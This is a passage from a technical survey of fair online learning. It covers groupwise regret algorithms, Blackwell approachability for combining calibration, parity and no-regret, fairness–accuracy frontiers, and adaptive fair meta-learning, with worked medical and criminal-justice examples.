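The 2019 method keeps a weight for every pair of expert and group, so it can't handle very large sets of experts, such as all linear formulas for predicting a patient's medical costs. In *Oracle Efficient Algorithms for Groupwise Regret* (2023), Acharya, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues solved this problem with two layers of learning. Each group has its own ordinary no-regret learner. AdaNormalHedge treats these learners as sleeping experts and combines those that are awake. The computing time grows only in proportion to the number of groups.

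They tested the method on medical costs and census incomes, with overlapping groups based on characteristics such as age, sex and race. It had lower regret in each group than a single online linear regression for everyone. In the medical data, regret in some age and sex groups was negative and still falling at the end of the run. Regret can be negative because the method combines several linear formulas for people who belong to several groups, which can be more accurate than the best single formula. Negative regret could be a source of inequality under the 2018 criterion, but here it only means better predictions.

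There may also be too many groups to list, for example if every weighted combination of age, income and other attributes can define one. *Group-wise oracle-efficient algorithms for online multi-group learning* (Deng, Hsu and Liu, 2024) uses an optimisation routine that searches for a group and an expert together. Earlier work had shown that no efficient method can succeed against an unrestricted adversary, so the paper uses a *smoothed* setting. The adversary can still choose outcomes freely, but it must draw each person's characteristics from a distribution whose density is at most $1/\sigma$ times that of a fixed one. With $\sigma=1$ everyone comes from the fixed distribution, and as $\sigma$ approaches zero the restriction disappears. The regret bound grows with the total number of people instead of the group's size, so it is weak for small groups. A second method has a bound that depends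 on the group's size, but it requires that a limited number of random perturbations be enough to stabilise the learner.

Two papers from 2026 obtain much faster learning by assuming that people are independent draws from one distribution. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues, January 2026) covers the case where each group has an expert that is always right about it. Error in a group of $n$ people then falls roughly like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. Earlier work had shown this for a finite list of groups, and the paper extends it to infinite families of limited complexity. Its method looks for a rule that fits all the data and agrees with some expert throughout each group. Finding such a rule is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. If the groups can be listed, this difficulty can be avoided by fitting one expert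 to each group on half the data, then using the other half to learn how to combine them.

In October, Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, showed that perfect experts are unnecessary. Let $D$ be the loss of any weighted mixture of the experts minus the loss of the group's best expert, for a random member of the group. Their condition is that, for some constant $\gamma$ and every mixture,

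$$\mathbb E[D^2]\le\gamma\,\mathbb E[D].$$

The random variation in the comparison must therefore shrink as a mixture's average loss approaches the best expert's, which makes the comparison quicker to settle. For yes-or-no outcomes, the condition holds if the group's best expert always predicts the likelier outcome and no member's chance of a positive outcome is too close to one half. If that chance is never between 40 and 60 per cent, $\gamma=5$ is enough.

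Another sufficient condition is that the best expert outperforms every other expert by a fixed margin within each combination of groups. Sun, Chzhen and colleagues prove that a margin across the group as a whole is not enough, because learning can then be slow no matter the method. Their method learns quickly in the groups that satisfy the condition and at the usual rate in the others, and using it doesn't require knowing which groups are which.

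The table compares how fast the bounds on average regret shrink, leaving out constants, logarithms and the complexity of the experts and groups. The last column is for a group of 10,000 in a population of a million.

| Method | Main condition | Average regret in a group of $n$ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blum and Lykouris | Experts and groups can be listed | $1/\sqrt n$ | 1% |
| Acharya and colleagues | Groups can be listed | $1/\sqrt n$, plus the group learner's own average regret | 1% or more |
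| Deng and colleagues | Smoothed adversary, $T$ people in all | $\sqrt{T/\sigma}\,/\,n$ | 10% if $\sigma=1$ |
| Ardeshir and colleagues | Independent draws, a perfect expert for each group | $1/n$ | 0.01% |
| Sun, Chzhen and colleagues | Independent draws | $1/n$ where their condition holds, otherwise $1/\sqrt n$ | 0.01% or 1% |

The faster rates of 2026 assume that people arrive as independent draws, so they don't apply to a clinic whose best expert changes with the seasons. The 2019 and 2023 guarantees still apply there, but they compare the learner only with the best fixed expert for each group. A learner that adapts to the seasons can do much better than these guarantees require.

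## What equality costs in accuracy, 2021 to 2026

The 2018 method keeps error rates equal only if the experts' own rates are already equal or nearly so. Most real predictors are more accurate for some groups than for others, so a learner may have to give up accuracy to make the groups' error rates equal. Suppose one group makes up 10 per cent of a clinic's patients, and even the best possible rule is wrong for 20 per cent of them because their symptoms are ambiguous. For everyone else, the best rule is wrong 2 per cent of the time. The lowest possible overall error rate is 3.8 per cent, but if the rates must be equal it is 20 per cent, because the first group's rate can't fall and everyone else's has to rise to 20 per cent. If the clinic allowed the first group's rate to be twice everyone else's, the lowest overall rate would be 11 per cent. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves a general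 version of this argument for any kind of loss.

An online learner has a harder task, because it must find out which rules are good while an adversary chooses the outcomes.

### Steering an average into a target region

In *A Unified Approach to Fair Online Learning via Blackwell Approachability* (2021), Chzhen, Giraud and Stoltz use a 1956 theory by the statistician David Blackwell to determine when a learner can have both accuracy and equality. Blackwell studied repeated games in which the result of each round is a list of numbers instead of a single one. The player tries to steer the average of all the lists so far, which is a point in space, into a target region. The region is *approachable* if the player can do this in the long run whatever the opponent does.

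Suppose a correct prediction has a payoff of 1 and a wrong one has a payoff of 0, so that equal average payoffs mean equal error rates. Each goal then has its own list and region.

- *No-regret.* The list has one entry for each action that the learner could have repeated in every round, such as "always predict positive". The entry is the learner's payoff minus that action's payoff. The target region contains the points with no negative entries.
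- *Equal average payoffs.* The list has two entries, one for the learner's average payoff in each group. The target region is the strip where the two differ by at most $\varepsilon$.

A learner that wants both joins the two lists and aims for the points that satisfy both conditions.

Blackwell's strategy works as follows in each round.

1. Find the point of the region that is closest to the current average.
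2. Draw a boundary through that point, at right angles to the line that joins it to the average. If the region is convex, all of it lies on the far side.
3. Choose probabilities for which the expected payoff of the next round also lies on the far side, or on the boundary, whatever the opponent does.

Let $d_t$ be the distance from the average to the region after $t$ rounds. Because of step 3, the new payoff doesn't push the average further away except through random variation, and on average

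$$(t+1)^2d_{t+1}^2\le t^2d_t^2+K,$$

where $K$ depends on how large the payoffs can be. Adding up the rounds gives a distance of at most about $\sqrt{K/T}$ after $T$ rounds. Regret matching is this strategy applied to the no-regret region. There we can take $K$ to be the number of experts, $d$, which gives the bound of $\sqrt{d/T}$ that Anagnostides and Zheng proved.

### When two goals are compatible

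Chzhen and colleagues adapt this theory to predictions about people. In each round, a person's group and visible features are a random draw from a fixed distribution, which the learner doesn't know. The learner sees the features and learns the group only after predicting. The adversary sees the features and, in one version, the group as well. If the learner can estimate the distribution well enough, a closed convex region $\mathcal C$ is approachable if and only if

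$$\text{for every } q \text{ there is a } p \text{ such that } \mathbb E[m(p,q)]\in\mathcal C .$$

Here $q$ is the adversary's plan for choosing outcomes from what it sees, $p$ is the learner's plan for choosing predictions from what it sees, and $m$ is the list of payoffs. The condition is easy to check because it lets the learner reply to a known $q$, although in the real game the learner has to predict without knowing $q$. If the learner has no good reply to some $q$, the adversary can repeat that $q$ in every round, and the average payoff stays a fixed distance from the region.

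Calibration and demographic parity are one compatible pair. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, about 30 per cent of the people who receive a forecast of 30 per cent have a positive outcome. Demographic parity here requires the average forecast to be the same in both groups. If the learner knew the adversary's plan, it could calculate the overall share of positive outcomes and give everyone that forecast. This forecast is calibrated and identical for both groups, so the condition holds. A learner can therefore meet both goals with a forecast that doesn't distinguish between people at all.

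A learner that isn't given group membership can't guarantee no-regret within each group. Suppose everyone in group A has a positive outcome and everyone in group B has a negative one, but their visible features are the same. Always predicting positive is perfect for group A, and always predicting negative is perfect for group B. A learner that predicts positive with probability $p$ has an error rate of $1-p$ in group A and $p$ in group B, so its average regret is at least one half in one of the groups. Blum and Lykouris avoid this problem because their learner is given group membership before it predicts. The learner here could achieve the same guarantees if the features always revealed the group.

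### The best trade-off when they are not

When two goals are incompatible, the same condition can show how close a learner can come to both. Chzhen and colleagues enlarge each target region until the condition holds. They do this for demographic parity and calibration within each group, which is stricter than calibration overall. For each permitted gap $\delta$ between the groups' average forecasts, they find the smallest calibration error, summed over the two groups, that the learner can guarantee.

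The answer depends on how much the groups' visible features differ. Let $D$ be the largest difference between the groups in the share of people with any given set of features. If 70 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B have a cough, and the groups are otherwise alike, then $D=0.3$. For gaps from zero to $D$, the smallest calibration error is approximately

$$1-\delta\ \text{ if the adversary sees the group},\qquad D-\delta\ \text{ if it does not.}$$

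With $D=0.3$ and a permitted gap of 0.1, the calibration error is 0.9 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. In both cases, raising the permitted gap by one point lowers the error by one point.

To see where the first formula comes from, suppose the adversary makes everyone in group A positive and everyone in group B negative. If the average forecasts are $a$ in group A and $b$ in group B, the calibration errors are $1-a$ and $b$. They add up to $1-(a-b)$, which is at least $1-\delta$.

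### No-regret with equal average payoffs

Chzhen and colleagues prove one negative and one positive result about the pair of goals that Blum and colleagues studied. The negative result concerns yes-or-no predictions. Suppose 75 per cent of group A and 25 per cent of group B have a runny nose, so $D=0.5$. None of the patients with a runny nose has a bacterial infection, but 45 per cent of the others do. "Not bacterial" is the better guess for every patient, so a no-regret learner must make it nearly every time. Its error rate is about 11 per cent in group A and 34 per cent in group B.

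In general, the adversary can produce a gap of $(\tfrac12-\varepsilon)D$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap that the user accepts. With a limit of five percentage points, the two goals conflict whenever $D$ exceeds about 11 per cent. Knowing each patient's group wouldn't help in the example, because every prediction of a bacterial infection would still make the learner less accurate on average. The clinic could equalise the rates only by making more mistakes in group A, which would raise the overall error rate from about 22 to 34 per cent if the groups are the same size.

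The positive result requires that the learner know each person's group and that each constant action have nearly the same average payoff in both groups, whatever the adversary's plan. Running a separate no-regret learner for each group then achieves both goals. The payoff condition is the counterpart of fairness in isolation, and Chzhen and colleagues call it "heavy" and "of limited interest".

They also write that their no-regret learners, like the 2018 one, end up doing as well as the best fixed action but no better. Blackwell's strategy alone doesn't ensure this. Once the average payoff is inside the no-regret region, the learner can do anything, including adapt to changes and beat the best fixed action in one group. If the target also requires equal payoffs, the learner has to correct any gap that this creates.

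Unlike in the 2018 setting, groups arrive at random, the learner may not know them in advance, and the payoff for each combination of prediction and outcome is fixed from the start. The 2018 adversary could choose every expert's loss in every round, and in the positive result it also chose which group came next. But random arrival doesn't remove the earlier conflict between equality and adapting to changes. An adversary that sees the group can recreate that conflict by tossing a coin for each outcome in group A and giving group B a long run of positive outcomes followed by an equally long run of negative ones.

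### One model for both groups

Using a separate learner for each group is often illegal or impractical, so a single model may have to serve everyone. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) studies this case for people drawn at random, and measures unfairness as the difference between the two groups' average errors. One model *dominates* another if it is no worse on group A's error, group B's error and the difference between them, and better on at least one of the three. The *fairness–accuracy frontier* is the set of models that no other model dominates.

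The definition counts the gap between the groups' error rates separately from the error rates themselves. It therefore permits levelling down, since a model can be on the frontier even if another model has lower error for both groups. In the clinic's shuffled example, fixed share is more accurate overall but Hedge has the smaller gap, so neither dominates the other.

If each group's best model has lower error on that group than on the other, the fairest model on the frontier lies between those two models. Moving along the frontier then lowers one group's error and raises the other's. Linear models always meet this condition when outcomes are equally noisy in both groups. If one group's outcomes are much noisier, that group may have higher error even under its own best model, and making the errors more equal can require raising both.

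The planner picks a point on the frontier by giving weight $\lambda$ to group A's error and $1-\lambda$ to group B's, and minimising the weighted total. With a limited sample, the fitted model misses this point. This can only raise the weighted total, but it may lower one group's error.

Suppose a model has one coefficient, whose best value is 0 for group A and 1 for group B. With suitable units, a coefficient $\beta$ adds $\beta^2$ to group A's unavoidable squared error and $(1-\beta)^2$ to group B's. A planner who gives group A a weight of 0.9 and group B a weight of 0.1 should choose $\beta=0.1$. A small sample might instead lead the planner to one of the other two coefficients in the table.

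| Coefficient | Extra error, group A | Extra error, group B | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the planner's target) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Both mistakes worsen the planner's weighted total by 0.01, but the first helps group B by 0.17 and the second hurts it by 0.19. A sample can therefore change the balance between the groups with little effect on the planner's total. These shifts may partly cancel out over many samples, but Fallah and colleagues find that in logistic regression and similar models, the average effect can still raise one group's error and lower the other's while the weighted total stays the same.

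The distance from the target is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of each group's sample size, so more data solves this problem. If the planner already knows how the features vary within each group, it should collect more data from groups that have more weight, noisier outcomes or features that matter more to its objective. If it doesn't know this and the groups are very different, it should sample them about equally, even if it gives one of them more weight.

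A model already in use may be well short of the best achievable tradeoff between accuracy and fairness, in which case making it fairer need not reduce its accuracy. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that in risk assessment, fewer false positives don't necessarily mean more false negatives.

### Unequal errors from too little data

Than also proves a lower bound for tasks where a perfect rule exists, so that equality and accuracy are compatible in principle. The learner receives $n$ independent examples and then chooses a yes-or-no rule. Than measures disparity as a ratio:

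$$\varepsilon_S=\frac{\text{error rate outside the group}}{\max(\text{error rate in the group},\,c)} .$$

The floor $c$, a number between 0 and 1, keeps the ratio from becoming huge when both rates are tiny. For every learner and every sample size, there is a task on which the expected ratio is at least 1/4.

In the proof, everyone in the group has a negative outcome. The rest of the population falls into at least $2n$ equally common types, and a coin toss decides the outcome for each type. After $n$ examples, the learner has seen at most half of the types and can only guess about the rest. Its expected error rate outside the group is therefore at least half of 1/2, or 1/4. The ratio's denominator is at most 1, so the expected ratio is also at least 1/4.

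This result's lower bound of 1/4 on the ratio of error rates doesn't rule out equality, which gives a ratio of 1. The proof does show that the learner can't be accurate outside the group. If it is accurate inside the group, as any sensible learner would be here, the error rates will differ, and it can avoid this gap only by making deliberate mistakes inside the group. The proof also doesn't show that small groups are worse off, as Than suggests, because the types that are hard to learn may make up most of the population.

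Than also concludes that strict fairness can require exponentially many examples, using a floor $c$ that shrinks slowly as the sample grows. But the bound on overall error holds for every $c$. When $c=1$, it implies that the worst-case error rate is at least a quarter of the share of people outside the group, however many examples the learner has. This difficulty exists with or without a fairness requirement.

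Unequal errors have a different cause here than in the 2018 work by Blum and colleagues. Than's learner may choose any rule, and the number of types grows with the sample, so it never has enough data. The learner in the 2018 work only has to compare a fixed list of experts, and its gap comes from the order of arrival. More data doesn't help there, because a longer run gives a learner that follows changes more time to benefit from them in one group.

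### Adapting to change under a fairness constraint

*Adaptive Fairness-Aware Online Meta-Learning for Changing Environments* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) presents FairSAOML, a method that adapts to changing conditions while limiting unfairness. The data arrive in batches, and the method keeps several copies of a model, which update at intervals of 1, 2, 4 or more batches. It gives more weight to the copies that have done well. Copies with short intervals can adjust quickly after a change. Each copy also has a penalty for unfairness, which rises while the model exceeds a set limit on unfairness and pushes it back towards that limit.

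The guarantee covers every stretch of $\tau$ consecutive batches out of $T$. Within each stretch, regret is at most of order $\sqrt{\tau\ln T}$, and the total amount by which the model exceeds the fairness limit is at most of order $(\tau T\ln T)^{1/4}$. If we ignore constants, the second bound is informative only for stretches longer than $(T\ln T)^{1/3}$, which is about 8 batches when $T = 96$.

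Zhao and colleagues tested the method, FairSAOML, on records of police stops in New York, with the city's boroughs as changing conditions. Each test used 96 batches from three boroughs in sequence, such as Brooklyn, Manhattan and then Staten Island. They compared black and non-black people by dividing one group's rate of positive predictions by the other's, both overall and among people with the same outcome. In the last several rounds these ratios were above 0.8, where 1 means equality. FairSAOML was also more accurate than most of the six alternatives. Fair methods designed for stable conditions failed to adapt when the borough changed, and adaptive methods without a fairness limit remained unfair. Results were similar for film recommendations, where the researchers created the changes themselves by reversing the sign of the features in the middle third of the data.

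FairSAOML is consistent with the 2018 theorem about learners that follow changes because its guarantee compares the learner only with models that meet the fairness limit in every batch. The theorem's experts are fair over the whole run but not at every point during it, as Guzmán and colleagues objected. If the limit applied to error rates, expert 1 in the shuffled example would not qualify as a benchmark for the first half of the run, so the guarantee would not require the learner to perform nearly as well as expert 1 there. The guarantee is therefore weaker than low shifting regret, and it is useless when no available model is fair in every batch.

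FairSAOML also applies its fairness limit to predictions instead of errors. If expert 1 always predicts positive and expert 2 always predicts negative, fixed share predicts positive for about half of each group over the whole shuffled run, but the groups' error rates still differ by about 49 percentage points.

Later methods make similar assumptions. In *Dynamic Environment Responsive Online Meta-Learning with Fairness Awareness*, the learner again selects its model from a set of fair ones. *Towards Fair Disentangled Online Learning for Changing Environments* (2023) assumes that only some of a model's parameters need to change with conditions, and that the rest stay fixed and keep its predictions fair.

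*Online Learning with Multiple Fairness Regularizers via Graph-Structured Feedback* (Zhou, Mareček and Shorten, 2025) relaxes the equality requirement. Its learner's reward is income minus a penalty for each kind of unfairness, and the penalties can change over time. For example, a social network might earn money from political advertising but incur penalties if some parties reach fewer people than others. An unfair policy is best whenever it adds more income than penalties. Because the learner doesn't guarantee equality, it can compete with a changing benchmark without contradicting the 2018 theorem.

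None of these methods achieves both low regret against every slowly changing sequence of experts and equal error rates on every sequence of people. They avoid the conflict by restricting the benchmark, measuring fairness differently, or treating equality as one objective among others.

### Allowing a small gap

Requiring exactly equal error rates may reduce accuracy much more than requiring nearly equal ones. In *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) propose minimising a weighted sum of errors while keeping the difference between groups' false negative rates within a tolerance $\tau$, such as five percentage points. They argue that this makes a solution easier to find and can improve accuracy, but they report no experiments. Their formula omits false positives, so predicting positive for everyone would solve it perfectly. The proposal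 makes sense only if both kinds of error count, as in their general description.

Wu and colleagues raise an objection to their own idea. Designers usually know which group will be on the worse side of the permitted gap. If a bank already rejects creditworthy black applicants more often than white ones, a five-point tolerance lets it continue. Reversing the gap in favour of black applicants would be a form of affirmative action and might be illegal.

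Results on the COMPAS data suggest that allowing a small tolerance can noticeably reduce overall error. Diana and colleagues limited the highest false positive rate in any group, which was about 37 per cent when they minimised overall error alone. The overall error rate was 44 per cent with a limit of zero and 39 per cent with a limit of 5 per cent. Their limit applied to each group's rate, not to the gap between groups.

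A tolerance can also ease a conflict between two definitions of fairness. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* shows that many more combinations of false positive and false negative rates become possible if the reliability of a high-risk label may differ slightly between groups. The improvement isn't always large. In the earlier rearrest example, letting the label be 55 per cent reliable instead of 60 in the group with fewer rearrests, with the same false negative rate, narrows the gap in false positive rates only from 23 points to 19.

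A tolerance of five points doesn't escape the 2018 theorem about learners that follow changes, because the gap there can approach 50 points. It does let the learner benefit a little from changes. By the earlier argument about shuffled cases, a learner whose expected gap is never more than $\alpha$ can't beat the best expert on $n$ patients by more than

$$\alpha+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln d}{n}} .$$

With two experts, 100,000 patients and a tolerance of five points, the limit is 5.4 points.

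A simple mixture achieves part of this. Suppose the clinic runs both Hedge and fixed share in each group and follows fixed share for a random tenth of its patients. When exactly one of two experts is right about each patient, the better expert is wrong at most half the time, so fixed share's gap can't be much more than 50 percentage points. In a long run, the mixture's gap is therefore at most about five points. In the shuffled example, the mixture avoids about 48 of the 485 extra errors that Hedge makes per thousand patients in group B. With a tolerance of ten points, the clinic could follow fixed share for a fifth of its patients and avoid about 97.
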